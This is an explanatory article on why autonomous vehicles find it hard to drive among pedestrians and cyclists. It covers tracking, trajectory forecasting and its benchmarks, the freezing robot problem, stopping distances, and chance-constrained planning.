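# Why driving through urban crowds is hard for autonomous vehicles

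## How an autonomous vehicle moves among pedestrians and cyclists

An autonomous vehicle is a car, van or shuttle in which sensors and software replace the human driver. Some already carry paying passengers. By December 2025, the driverless-taxi company Waymo had covered well over 100 million fully autonomous miles, according to its own *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). On a motorway, the software deals mostly with other vehicles, which keep to lanes and usually change speed gradually. A busy city street adds pedestrians and cyclists, who can stop or turn within a step and often pass within arm's reach of the car. Planning software that copes in light traffic tends to fail there by making the vehicle either stop and remain stuck or move into a gap that is too small.

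Suppose a car is turning right at a junction with traffic lights, in a country that drives on the right. The car has a green light, and pedestrians have a walk signal to cross the street it is turning into. A dozen people are on the crossing, and more step off the kerb every few seconds. A cyclist is coming up on the car's right and going straight on. To finish the turn, the car has to cross the cyclist's path and then the crossing, where pedestrians have priority. Human drivers meet this conflict so often that the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA, 1998) wrote procedures for estimating how pedestrians and cyclists affect the capacity of a signalled junction.

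### From sensors to steering

Engineers have traditionally split the driving software into stages that run in sequence, many times a second. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes what each stage passes to the next.

The vehicle first detects and tracks the people and the bicycle at the junction. It scans the area with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and its software links each new sighting to earlier ones so that a person keeps the same label over time. The output is a list with entries such as "pedestrian, 9 metres ahead and 2 metres to the left, walking right at 1.3 metres per second". This stage is error-prone in crowds because people can hide one another from the sensors. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, describes a first attempt at tracking people in a university cafeteria with a single overhead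 camera. The system tracked shadows and pizzas as well as people, and sometimes registered one person as several.

The forecasting stage adds a future path for each person on the list, usually covering several seconds. Methods range from extending the person's current speed and direction in a straight line to using large neural networks, and many include an uncertainty estimate that grows the further ahead they predict. For the pedestrian above, the forecast might put her in the middle of the car's path in two seconds, give or take a metre.

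Planning combines those forecasts with the map, the route and the traffic rules to produce a trajectory, which is a series of positions for the car with a time for each. Here the car might plan to let the cyclist go by, creep to the edge of the crossing, wait, and pass behind the last of the current group. Control then converts the trajectory into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes control as the layer between the car's decisions and its physical movement.

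The car repeats the whole sequence on fresh data a fraction of a second later, so it can respond when somebody drops a bag and turns back. But errors in one step affect the steps that follow. If the tracker misses a child behind an adult, the system cannot forecast the child's path or plan to avoid the child. In the traditional arrangement, the system also completes the forecast before the planner chooses what the car will do, so the forecast cannot account for how people would respond to that choice.

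Newer systems blur the boundaries between these stages. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces the change to a mismatch between them. Engineers may tune detection to a score that has little to do with planning, and forecasting modules may produce predictions that the planner cannot use. A typical detection score, for example, penalises missing a pedestrian on the far pavement as much as missing one directly in front of the car. "End-to-end" systems train the parts together. In the extreme case, a single neural network turns camera images into control commands; Nebot and Berrio Perez give Tesla's 2024 software as an example. Waymo also trains its components together, but its system still represents objects, forecasts of other road users and candidate trajectories explicitly, and a separate onboard layer checks the trajectories. All of these systems still have to detect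 people, predict their movements, choose a path and follow it.

### Crowd density

Crowd density is the number of people per square metre around the vehicle or robot. If people stood on a square grid, the distance between neighbours would be one divided by the square root of the density. Neighbours would be about 3.2 metres apart at 0.1 people per square metre, 1.8 metres apart at 0.3, and 1 metre apart at 1.

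Two other measures make these figures more concrete. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, count the people within a given radius of the robot, which in a roughly uniform crowd is the density times the area of the circle. The New York City Department of City Planning's *Pedestrian Level of Service Study, Phase I* (2006) reproduces the grades that American traffic engineers give to walkways, from A (free movement) to F (shuffling). The grades are based on square feet per person, converted here.

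| People per m² | Even spacing | Average number within 2 m | Walkway grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 m | 1.3 | A: people choose their own speed and path |
| 0.3 | 1.8 m | 3.8 | C: normal walking speed, minor conflicts where people cross |
| 1 | 1.0 m | 12.6 | E: nearly everyone slows, and crossing the flow is very difficult |

For people who walk in bunches, as they do when a signal releases them, the grade is generally one level worse.

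People in real crowds are not evenly spaced. *From Crowd Dynamics to Crowd Safety* (2008), a video study of pilgrims, found that the highest local densities were roughly twice the average. Those crowds averaged between 1.6 and 5 people per square metre, far denser than the crowds at most street crossings, so the factor of two is only a rough guide there. Clumping may explain why Trautman calls 1 person per square metre "shoulder to shoulder", even though people spaced on a regular grid would stand a metre apart.

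Two studies that both report a density of 0.3 may have tested rather different conditions, because the figure can depend on how researchers measure it. Adrian, Amos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Glossary for Research on Human Crowd Dynamics* that density is well defined only for large, evenly spread crowds. For a handful of people in a small space, the figure depends on where the observer draws the boundary and whether the method counts the people in an area or calculates the space nearest to each person.

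### Freezing and forcing

Trautman and Krause (2010) gave an early account of the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. The problem occurs when a planner classifies every path forward as unsafe and stops, or makes needless detours, even though a passable route exists. The detours can also be dangerous. In one of Trautman's cafeteria runs, the robot swung so wide to make way for people that it hit a wall, while the people were passing between one another.

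A planner that must keep a fixed distance from people can get stuck even when it has room to pass. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot whose software must keep a minimum distance Ω from everybody. Suppose several people stand in front of the robot, all within Ω of it, with neighbours less than 2Ω apart. Any path between two neighbours comes closer than Ω to at least one of them, so the software rules out every forward movement, and the robot halts or rocks back and forth. With Ω set at 1 metre, a gap of 1.9 metres counts as closed, though a robot 40 centimetres wide would easily fit through.

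An autonomous car fails by freezing when it stays put even though a gap has opened that a careful human driver would use. It waits because the pedestrians' forecast paths, with their margins of uncertainty, still cover the gap. A car that waits at a crossing while a dozen people with priority walk past is obeying the law, but the two kinds of waiting can look identical from the pavement.

The opposite failure is forcing a way through. *EvoPlan* (2026) shows this in simulation, with a robot carrying out tasks in a factory among up to 50 walking people. With 10 people, the robot kept about a metre away from everyone and hit nobody. As the number rose, its planner could no longer find a path outside people's 1.2-metre personal zones, so it passed closer to them to keep moving. At 50 people, it averaged about 2.5 collisions per run. The factory floor was large, so the average density was still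 only 0.041 people per square metre, and the trouble must have come from local clusters.

In the same small simulated arena, Zhang and colleagues found that a planner based on geometric rules for mutual avoidance stayed relatively safe but often froze, while earlier learned planners collided far more often. With one fixed clearance, a larger Ω closes more usable gaps, and a smaller one leaves less room for forecast errors. *HiCrowd* (2026), whose robot moved through crowds at a museum and at Expo 2025 in Osaka, still treats freezing as a key obstacle.

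### How far ahead the car must look

To always be able to stop in time, a car needs to forecast people's movements for at least as long as it takes to stop. If the car travels at speed v, reacts after a delay t and then brakes at a constant rate a, it stops in time t + v/a, over a distance of vt + v²/(2a).

If a car brakes at 5 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.5 seconds, it needs about 11 metres and 2.2 seconds to stop from 30 km/h (8.3 metres per second). It travels 4.2 metres before the brakes act and 6.9 metres while braking. From 10 km/h, it needs about 2.2 metres and 1.1 seconds to stop.

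These assumptions describe firm braking that is still below the car's maximum. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) classes a stop at a line as aggressive if it requires more than 4.5 metres per second squared. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a draft that reproduces the United Nations rules on automatic emergency braking, requires a dry test road that allows 9 metres per second squared or the car's own maximum, whichever is lower. At 9, the stop from 30 km/h shrinks to about 8 metres and 1.4 seconds, and the car covers more than half of that distance before the brakes act. The half-second delay is also plausible. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches to an Emergency Obstacle* (2021) cites about 170 milliseconds for an automatic braking system to sense the need to brake,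 200 for braking and 50 for detection error. A human driver takes about 700 milliseconds to sense and respond.

A person walking at 1.3 metres per second covers 2.8 metres in the 2.2 seconds the faster car needs to stop, which is enough to cross the car's path. In the 1.1 seconds a car needs to stop from 10 km/h, the same person covers 1.4 metres. A slower car therefore doesn't have to predict people's movements as far ahead, so its predictions can't be wrong by as much distance. A cyclist at 15 km/h covers about 9 metres in 2.2 seconds and 4.4 metres in 1.1 seconds. The car travels only 2.2 metres while stopping from 10 km/h, so a bicycle coming up from behind gains about 2 metres on it.

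Driving slowly is a disadvantage when the car moves through a gap between pedestrians instead of stopping short of it, because the car spends longer in their path. A car 4.5 metres long has to travel 7.5 metres to clear a crossing 3 metres deep, which takes 0.9 seconds at 30 km/h and 2.7 seconds at 10 km/h. The slow car can stop partway if somebody steps out, but it then blocks the crossing with people on both sides. A planner that requires a clear path for the whole manoeuvre has to forecast further ahead at low speed, and it may never find a clear path in a steady stream of pedestrians.

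### Cars compared with the robots in crowd experiments

Most controlled experiments on moving through crowds use small wheeled robots, because it would be irresponsible to let an experimental car fail among pedestrians. Trautman used a Pioneer 3-DX, which is about 40 centimetres wide and weighs about 9 kilograms without added equipment. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues used a Clearpath Jackal and a Turtlebot, which are also small. A passenger car is about 1.8 metres wide and weighs around 1,500 kilograms, and electric taxis often weigh more.

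A car needs more space between people than the robot does because it is wider. Suppose both must stay half a metre from anyone's body, and a body is half a metre wide. To pass between two people, the robot needs them to stand about 1.9 metres apart, centre to centre, and the car needs about 3.3 metres. If people stand on an even grid, those spacings mean roughly 0.3 and 0.1 person per square metre. Unless people move aside, the car therefore stops fitting between them at about a third of the density at which the robot does.

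Speed also matters. Trautman capped the robot at 0.3 metres per second, about 1 km/h, and it could stop in half a second, within 15 centimetres. That allowed a simple safety rule, under which a person walking nearby triggered an emergency stop if the robot came within a metre of an obstacle and neither side seemed to be avoiding the collision. On the braking figures above, a car could stop within a metre only if it were travelling below about 5.5 km/h.

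Robots of this kind turn on the spot by driving their left and right wheels at different speeds. A car cannot move sideways and turns in an arc with a radius of about 5 metres, with its rear wheels cutting inside the front ones. It also has to keep to its lane, obey signals and stay off the pavement. A robot can make a long detour around a group, but a car halfway through a turn usually cannot, so a car that freezes mostly stands still, often with traffic behind it. Road rules also help, because people stop streaming across when the walk signal eventually ends.

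A car is far more dangerous than a small robot if it hits someone. At 10 km/h a 1,500-kilogram car carries about 5,800 joules of kinetic energy, against roughly 1 joule for a 20-kilogram robot at Trautman's top speed. Only part of the car's energy would go into the person it struck, but a fall under the wheels can kill at any speed. People may also respond differently to a car. Cafeteria patrons at first overlooked Trautman's robot, especially above 0.3 person per square metre, so it was given extra camera arms, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. A car is much harder to overlook. The robot experiments are good evidence of how planners fail, but the crowd densities at which they fail do not apply directly to cars.

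### Four explanations

Researchers and engineers explain the difficulty in four main ways. Pedestrians and cyclists may be too hard to predict, so that any accurate forecast of where they could be in the next few seconds covers every gap the car could use. It may be a mistake to predict people's movements as if the car were absent, when they in fact slow down, speed up or step aside to let it through. If a car always yields, people may take advantage by walking out in front of it. Or driving through crowds may be a skill that engineers cannot write down as rules, so software has to learn it from large amounts of data.

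## The case that people are too hard to predict

A planner uses a forecast of where pedestrians will be. If a pedestrian could be anywhere on a large patch of road two seconds from now, the car cannot safely use that patch, however good its planner is. People who hold this view therefore blame the forecast when a car freezes or forces its way through a crowd.

In the 2.2 seconds that a car needs to stop from 30 km/h, a pedestrian could walk to any point within 2.8 metres, an area of about 25 square metres. At a crowd density of 0.1 people per square metre, each person has only 10 square metres. The areas that people could reach therefore add up to two and a half times the ground available, and a car that had to avoid all of them could not move. A car at 10 km/h stops sooner, which reduces the reachable area to about 6 square metres per person. Forecasting narrows these areas to the places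 people are likely to go, but on this view it cannot narrow them enough in a busy street.

### Why pedestrians are hard to forecast

A car's sensors cannot detect where a pedestrian is going. A man walking along the kerb may be heading for the crossing, the bus stop beyond it or a shop at the end of the street, and his track looks the same until he turns. Lanes limit where a driver is likely to go, but the map constrains people on foot much less, as *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) notes. Knowing where people usually turn does help. *Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (2020) describes a model built around the points where walkers change direction. Its predictions included the walker's true end point 95% of the time, against 39% for a straight line. The comparison favours the model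 somewhat, because it could predict several end points and a straight line only one.

People also stop and turn without warning. A person walking at 1.3 metres per second who stops abruptly will be 2.6 metres short of a straight-line forecast two seconds later. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) tested forecasts on recordings of 1,950 pedestrians in five places. The worst forecast in one scene was for a person who made a sharp turn that nothing in their earlier movement indicated. Another person in that scene curved left and then went back to the right, so a forecast that continued the curve would also have been wrong.

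Some of these changes are reactions to other pedestrians. *Experimental and modelling studies of collision avoidance strategy choices and behavioural characteristics* describes controlled experiments in which streams of walkers crossed. The walkers avoided one another by speeding up, slowing down, going around or stopping, and did so more often as density rose. The software therefore needs to predict the movements of a person's neighbours to predict that person's movements in a crowd.

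Pedestrians in a group are easier to predict while the group stays together. *Enhanced pedestrian trajectory prediction via overlapping field-of-view domains and integrated Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* observes that people walking side by side tend to stay side by side. One member's movement is therefore a good guide to the others'. Prediction becomes hard when a group splits, for instance when one friend stops to tie a shoe and the rest either wait or walk on.

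Positions alone cannot capture pedestrian behaviour that depends on intentions, gaze, gestures or speech, as Alia, Chraibi and Seyfried (2025) point out in *Social LSTM with Dynamic Occupancy Modeling for Realistic Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction*. For example, someone reading a phone and someone watching the car may approach the kerb on the same path and at the same speed, but only the second is likely to stop because of the car. The car's cameras may detect which way a head is turned, but less reliably at a distance, in the dark or when other heads block the view.

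The software predicts where pedestrians will go by extending their past movement, so it can't do this for someone hidden behind a parked van. At 30 km/h, the car cannot stop in time for a pedestrian who walks into view less than 2.8 metres from its path. If the van is parked a metre from that path, the car has about 0.8 seconds of warning. It therefore has to slow down before reaching the van, even though there is usually nobody behind it.

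In a crowd, a tracker may lose a man behind somebody else for half a second and start a new track when he reappears, which discards his earlier movement. It may also swap the labels of two people who pass close together. If they are half a metre apart and the tracker updates ten times a second, the swap looks like a sudden movement at 5 metres per second, and a naive forecast would wrongly predict that someone walking is about to run. Trackers smooth out many such errors. The accuracy figures below leave out much of a car's difficulty with tracking, because many of the crowd recordings behind them came from overhead cameras, which can see people who would be hidden from a car.

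### Cyclists

Cyclists combine some of the freedom of pedestrians with some of the speed of vehicles. Riehl, El-Baklish and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great GATsBi* that a bicycle, like a car, cannot move sideways, but its rider keeps to lanes less strictly than a driver does and may change direction suddenly. At higher speeds, the same error in forecast direction produces a larger error in position. If the forecast heading is 10 degrees off, after two seconds a walker is about 0.45 metres from the forecast position and a cyclist at 15 km/h is about 1.5 metres from it.

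A cyclist balances by constantly making small steering corrections, so a bicycle weaves, especially at low speed, as when the rider sets off from a signal or squeezes past a queue of cars. The vehicle's software has to distinguish a wobble from the start of a turn. A cyclist may also move from the road to a cycle lane and then the pavement, and people ride differently in each.

Some cyclists ride through red lights while others wait, but it is not clear that rule-breaking explains much of the forecast error. Kohaut, Divo and colleagues (2026), in *Driving, Fast or Slow?*, turned written traffic rules into logic programs and used them to re-rank the forecasts of three neural networks. This improved the average-error score of the top-ranked forecast for cyclists by only 0.1% to 0.6%. Cyclists may follow the rules too loosely for the rules to help, or the networks may already have learned most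 of the useful information in the rules from data. Forecasts for vehicles improved just as little, which favours the second explanation.

Researchers have also studied cyclists less than pedestrians and motor vehicles. Riehl and colleagues recorded more than 25 cyclists on a circular track, with 6 to 22 riding at once. Their best model's forecast was off by 0.19 metres after one second, 0.49 after two, 1.26 after three and 2.38 after four. A car that only needs to stop can manage with the first two seconds of the forecast, but one turning across a cyclist's path often needs the later ones. The track had no junctions, signals or cars, so errors on a real street are probably larger.

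### How software forecasts movement

The simplest method assumes constant velocity, so a person at position x moving with velocity v is forecast to be at x + vt after t seconds. It needs no training data and doesn't account for other people. The robot planner in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) still uses it for pedestrians who are walking straight. More elaborate physics can be less accurate. In the cycling experiment, a forecast that assumed constant acceleration was off by 4.0 metres after three seconds, compared with 1.5 metres for constant velocity, presumably because riders soon stop accelerating.

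Social force models add the influence of other people. Helbing and Molnár, who introduced the approach in 1995, treated each pedestrian as a particle under several forces. Dang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Free Energy-Inspired Cognitive Risk Integration for AV Navigation in Pedestrian-Rich Environments*, start from a version in which one force steers the person towards a goal:

F(goal) = (v₀e − v) / τ

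Here v₀ is the speed the person would like to walk at, e is the direction of the goal, v is the current velocity, and τ is the time the person takes to adjust. Each neighbour adds a push directly away from itself, with strength

F(push) = A · exp((r − d) / B)

where d is the distance between the two people, r is the sum of their body radii, and A and B set the strength and reach of the push. Every extra distance B between them cuts the push to 37% of its previous value. The computer adds up the forces on everyone, moves everyone forward by a fraction of a second and repeats. A vehicle can exert a push as well. But the model needs a goal for each person, which is exactly what the car cannot observe, and values of A and B that fit one crowd may not fit another.

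Learned models replace these hand-written forces with a neural network trained on recorded tracks. In Social LSTM, an early and much-copied example, the model gives each person a network that stores their recent movement, and the networks of nearby people share information. Models for driving usually take in the street map too, and predict several possible futures, with a probability for each. For a woman at the kerb, the output might be a 70% chance that she waits, 20% that she crosses and 10% that she turns back.

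Good weights are hard to learn because each recording contains only the one thing the woman did. *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual training method strongly corrects only the forecast closest to the real outcome. The network may then produce several near-copies of one future, with confidence scores that barely distinguish them.

### How researchers score forecasts

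Average displacement error is the mean distance between a person's forecast and actual positions over the forecast period. Final displacement error is the distance at the end of that period. If a forecast is off by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 metres after one, two, three and four seconds, its average displacement error is 0.5 metres and its final displacement error is 0.8 metres.

When a model gives several forecasts, researchers often score only the most accurate one. *Recent Deep Learning in Crowd Behaviour Analysis* (2025) reports the lowest error among 20 forecasts for most of the methods it compares. This score overstates how useful the forecasts are to a car, which has to act before it's clear which one is right. Suppose a pedestrian will walk around a puddle on either the left or the right, and the model forecasts both. Its score will be nearly perfect whichever way she goes, but the forecasts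 don't show which side the car should leave free.

Schöller and colleagues showed how much scoring only the best of several forecasts can reduce the measured error. They made 20 copies of each constant-velocity forecast and added a random error to the direction of each, with a standard deviation of 25 degrees. Scoring only the closest copy cut the average displacement error from 0.39 to 0.28 metres, although the random angles contained no information about any pedestrian. Strong modern networks show a similar gap. *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026) lists results for a network called QCNet on Argoverse 2, a public benchmark for forecasts six seconds ahead. Averaged over all types of road user, QCNet's final error was 1.29 metres for the best of its six forecasts and 4.30 metres when it could submit only one.

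One reason to score a prediction model on the best of several forecasts is that scoring a single forecast can reward the model for averaging the likely paths. If a pedestrian could walk around either side of a puddle, the average path goes straight through it, which the pedestrian won't do. A best-of-several score shows whether the forecasts included the path the pedestrian took, but a car also needs a short list of forecasts with the right probabilities.

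### From one person to ten

The number of possible futures grows quickly with the number of people. If each of ten pedestrians might wait, cross or turn back, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. With six options each, there are about 60 million.

Software can discard most of these combinations, because many would have people walking through one another and someone on the far pavement hardly matters to the car. Zhou and colleagues' newer system forecasts six futures for the whole scene instead of combining six for each person, but those six must represent all the combinations that remain plausible.

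Small error rates also add up in a crowd. Benchmarks count a miss when none of a model's forecasts ends close enough to where the person actually went, and *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives 2 metres as the usual limit. An earlier system by Zhou and colleagues missed 7.8% of pedestrians. If misses were independent, that system would have about a 55% chance of missing at least one of ten pedestrians. Misses probably cluster in difficult scenes, which would lower the overall chance but mean more misses in those scenes.

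### How accurate forecasts are now

In 2019, Schöller and colleagues found that neural networks did not clearly predict pedestrians' movements better than a constant-velocity forecast, which assumes that each person keeps walking at the same speed in the same direction. They trained several networks on data from four places, tested them on a fifth and repeated this for each place, forecasting 4.8 seconds ahead. The constant-velocity forecast had an average displacement error of 0.39 metres and a final error of 0.83 metres, compared with 0.44 and 0.91 metres for the best network that gave a single forecast. This was partly because the networks had learned patterns specific to the training places, such as the direction in which most people walked, which made their forecasts worse elsewhere. Information about a person's earlier movement or about nearby people helped very little.

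Learned models have since outperformed the constant-velocity model, mainly on longer forecasts. In *Predicting pedestrian trajectories at different densities*, Korbmacher, Dang and Tordeux (2023) found that constant velocity did reasonably well over 1.2 seconds, but its error was nearly double that of the other methods over 4.8 seconds. For the cyclists on the circular track, the best model had an average displacement error of 0.75 metres over four seconds, against 0.94 for constant velocity. Both tests used training and test data from the same recordings, so the networks may have benefited from training on the same location. Schöller and colleagues had designed their test to remove that advantage.

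The large driving benchmarks are a better guide to what a car can do. Waymo's benchmark contains more than 570 hours of driving, according to *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), and averages its scores over forecasts of 3, 5 and 8 seconds. The table gives Zhou and colleagues' results for an entry that won one track of Waymo's 2024 challenge and for their own entry, which won the 2025 challenge on interacting road users. The last row gives Kohaut and colleagues' results for QCNet on Argoverse 2.

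| Benchmark and forecast scored | Measure | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo 2024, one road user, best of six | Average error | 0.34 m | 0.69 m | 0.68 m |
| | Final error | 0.71 m | 1.41 m | 1.40 m |
| | Misses | 7.8% | 17.1% | 11.3% |
| Waymo 2025, interacting road users, best of six | Average error | 0.61 m | 0.92 m | 0.79 m |
| | Final error | 1.32 m | 2.06 m | 1.69 m |
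| | Misses | 36.0% | 49.0% | 28.4% |
| Argoverse 2, 6 seconds, top-ranked forecast | Final error plus penalty | 1.87 | 3.50 | 4.90 |

The 2025 figures are worse partly because each forecast has to be right about several people at once and the challenge selects road users who are affecting one another. These situations matter most for a car at a crossing. Forecasting has still improved a great deal. Across all road users, the 2025 winner's average error was 0.77 metres, compared with 1.91 metres for Waymo's baseline network.

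According to *Pivot-Centric Trajectory Prediction* (2026), the Argoverse score penalises misplaced confidence by adding (1 − p)² to the distance, where p is the highest probability the model gave to any of its forecasts. With six forecasts, p is at least one sixth, so the penalty cannot exceed 0.69. The actual final error after six seconds is therefore between about 1.2 and 1.9 metres for pedestrians, and between 2.8 and 3.5 metres for cyclists.

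Cyclists have the highest miss rates, but much of the extra prediction error comes from their speed. In six seconds, a cyclist at 15 km/h covers 25 metres, while a pedestrian covers about 8. As a share of the distance covered, the error is at least as large for pedestrians as for cyclists.

### Does the error grow with crowd density?

Errors in forecasting pedestrians' movements, measured in metres, mostly don't rise with crowd density. One would expect them to if difficulty with prediction were the reason planners fail in crowds. The standard pedestrian recordings have average densities between 0.13 and 0.38 people per square metre, roughly the range a car might meet in a busy street. Korbmacher and colleagues found no steady rise in error across these recordings. For example, pedestrians on one shopping street, at 0.27 people per square metre, were easier to forecast than those at a university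 entrance, at 0.14.

Data from denser crowds are scarce because the people in them are hard to track. In *Toward Better Pedestrian Trajectory Predictions*, Korbmacher and Tordeux (2024) recorded 5,195 pedestrian tracks from above at the 2022 Festival of Lights in Lyon, at densities from 0.2 to 2.2 people per square metre. Displacement error, the distance between predicted and actual positions, generally fell as density rose, because people slowed down and covered less ground. Alia and colleagues later trained an improved version of Social LSTM on the same recordings to predict people's paths four seconds ahead. The spacing column below assumes that people are evenly spaced on a grid at the middle of each density band.

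| People per m² | Even spacing | Final error | Error as share of spacing | Forecasts with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.7 | 1.5 m | 0.68 m | 45% | 35% |
| 0.7–1.2 | 1.0 m | 0.51 m | 49% | 22% |
| 1.2–1.6 | 0.85 m | 0.38 m | 44% | 26% |
| 1.6–2.2 | 0.73 m | 0.36 m | 49% | 46% |

The forecast error roughly halved from the sparsest band to the densest, but so did the space between people, so the error stayed at a little under half of that space. The forecasts also had people colliding most often in the densest band. Some of those collisions are false, because the test treats each person as a disc 40 centimetres wide, and people in a tight crowd stand closer together than that.

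The Lyon data come from one square during one festival, where many people were filing out in the same direction with no cars among them. Korbmacher and colleagues tested predictions in laboratory corridors where people walked both ways, at average densities up to 3 people per square metre. As density rose, the constant-velocity model's error fell, while Social LSTM's error tended to increase.

A more defensible version of the argument is that the same prediction error matters more in a crowd, where there is less room. Constant-velocity forecasts had an average final error of 0.83 metres after 4.8 seconds. If two people might each end up that much closer to the car than forecast, the gap it needs between them grows from about 3.3 metres to about 5. With people spaced on an even grid, the highest density at which the car still fits drops from roughly 0.1 people per square metre to 0.04. A shorter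 forecast would add less to the gap, and a planner that allowed for more than the average error would need even wider gaps.

### What this view recommends

If predicting what people will do is the main difficulty, engineers should first improve what the car can detect. Sensors mounted higher on the vehicle, or on lamp posts, could track people who would otherwise be hidden behind a van or another pedestrian. Cameras that detect gaze and gestures could help distinguish a pedestrian looking at a phone from one watching the car. Some uncertainty will remain, because no sensor can detect a decision that a pedestrian hasn't made yet.

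Models also need more recordings of cyclists and dense crowds, especially crowds with vehicles in them. The variety of recordings probably matters more than their total length. If networks learn patterns specific to particular places, another thousand hours from the same junctions will help less than a few hundred from new ones.

The remaining recommendation is calibrated uncertainty, meaning that the model's probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. When a model gives pedestrians a 20% chance of stepping out, about one in five should do so. Engineers have to check this over thousands of scenes because each scene has only one outcome. Overconfident forecasts can lead a car into a gap that is about to close, and underconfident ones make it reject gaps that would have stayed open. But calibration does not make a forecast narrower. In a dense crowd, even a perfectly calibrated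 forecast may give each gap a chance of being occupied that is too high to ignore.

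## What planning methods do when predictions grow uncertain

A planner has to choose a movement several times a second, even when its forecast is vague. Whether the car then freezes or forces its way through depends largely on how the software uses uncertainty to set the car's distance from people, and on what it does when no movement passes its safety test.

### Reacting to the current scene

A reactive planner chooses the next movement from the current scene and looks ahead a second or less. One example is the dynamic window approach, which Fox, Burgard and Thrun published in 1997. It lists the combinations of forward speed and turning rate that the robot could reach in the next fraction of a second, simulates the short arc each would produce, and rejects any from which the robot could not stop before hitting something. It scores the rest for heading, clearance and speed, and the robot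 carries out the best one.

In its basic form, the dynamic window approach treats pedestrians as fixed obstacles at their current positions. It uses no forecast, so the calculation stays the same when people become harder to predict. The problem appears only when somebody walks into the arc the robot has just chosen. In simulations by Sathyamoorthy and colleagues, one pedestrian walked straight towards a robot at 1 metre per second and stopped in front of it. The robot counted as frozen if it got stuck or rocked back and forth for more than 10 seconds. With the dynamic window approach, it froze in every trial when the pedestrian started 3 metres away, and in 87% of trials when the pedestrian started 4 metres away. Two learned planners froze in 81% to 100% of the same trials.

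Ignoring future movement can also cause collisions. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* compared two planners in 300 simulated runs along a 14-metre corridor, where the robot had 20 seconds to reach its goal. Both planned four seconds ahead, but one treated people as stationary, while the other moved them along their forecast paths and penalised the robot for being near or in front of them.

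| Walkers | Current positions only: collided | With forecasts: collided | With forecasts: ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 0% | 7% |
| 4 | 71% | 0% | 22% |
| 7 | 82% | 0% | 59% |

The timeouts came from the planner's very heavy penalty for coming close to anyone, not from forecast error. The simulated walkers moved in straight lines or circles, and the forecasts used the same lines and circles. With seven walkers, the average path grew to nearly 19 metres. The walkers also never moved aside, which made the task harder than a real corridor would be.

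### Chance constraints and the gap a car needs

Receding-horizon planning usually accounts for future movement. In each cycle, the software searches for the series of speed and steering commands that makes the best progress over the next few seconds without breaking any constraints. The vehicle carries out only the first command, and the software then searches again with fresh data.

Uncertainty enters through the constraints. A chance constraint limits the estimated probability of a collision at each moment of the plan:

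P(distance to the person > r) ≥ 1 − ε

Here r is the sum of the vehicle's and the person's radii, and ε is the allowed risk, such as 0.01. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the software can replace this rule with a minimum distance of r + zs from the person's forecast position, where s is the forecast's standard deviation and z depends only on ε. This distance grows as the allowed risk falls or the forecast becomes less certain.

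As an illustration, suppose a car 2 metres wide passes midway between two people, each with a radius of 0.3 metres. If the software knew exactly where they would be, their centres would have to be 2.6 metres apart. With uncertain forecasts, the car needs a margin on both sides:

gap = 2.6 + 2zs

| Allowed risk | Gap if s = 0.5 m | Gap if s = 1.1 m |
|---|---|---|
| 5% per person (z = 1.64) | 4.2 m | 6.2 m |
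| 1% per person (z = 2.33) | 4.9 m | 7.7 m |
| 1% in total, shared among 20 people (z = 3.29) | 5.9 m | 9.8 m |

These values of s are realistic. The constant-velocity forecasts that Schöller and colleagues tested were off by an average of 0.83 metres after 4.8 seconds. If the errors are normally distributed and equal in all directions, that corresponds to an s of about 0.66 metres. People on an even grid stand 4.9 metres apart at about 0.04 people per square metre, and 7.7 metres apart at less than 0.02. A car following this rule would therefore wait at a crossing that most drivers would call nearly empty.

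Sharing the risk equally among 20 people is wasteful, because 18 of them may be nowhere near the gap. If the software split the whole 1% risk between the two people beside the gap, the car would need 5.2 metres instead of 5.9.

The bell curve also describes some pedestrians badly. A woman at the kerb will either wait or cross, and she is unlikely to end up halfway between. *Scenario-Based Trajectory Optimization in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (de Groot, Brito and colleagues, 2021) handles such cases by sampling many possible positions for each person from the forecast. The software treats each sampled position as an ordinary obstacle and discards most of them as irrelevant before it searches for a path. This method works with any shape of forecast, but it does not make the car less cautious. If the woman has a 20% chance of crossing and the limit on collision risk is 1%, the plan must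 avoid her crossing path as if she were certain to take it.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (Mustafa, de Groot and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations of this kind of planner with different risk limits. The table gives results for a small robot among 10 pedestrians, with 100 runs per row. The pedestrians' velocities varied at random, giving an s of about 0.45 metres after four seconds. A run counted as temporary freezing if the robot took more than two seconds to set off again from a standstill.

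| Risk limit | Froze temporarily | Collided | Highest estimated risk | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 0% | 2.1% | 18.9 s |
| 10% | 18% | 2% | 6.4% | 18.0 s |
| 20% | 8% | 3% | 11.1% | 16.4 s |
| Switching between the three | 10% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.7 s |

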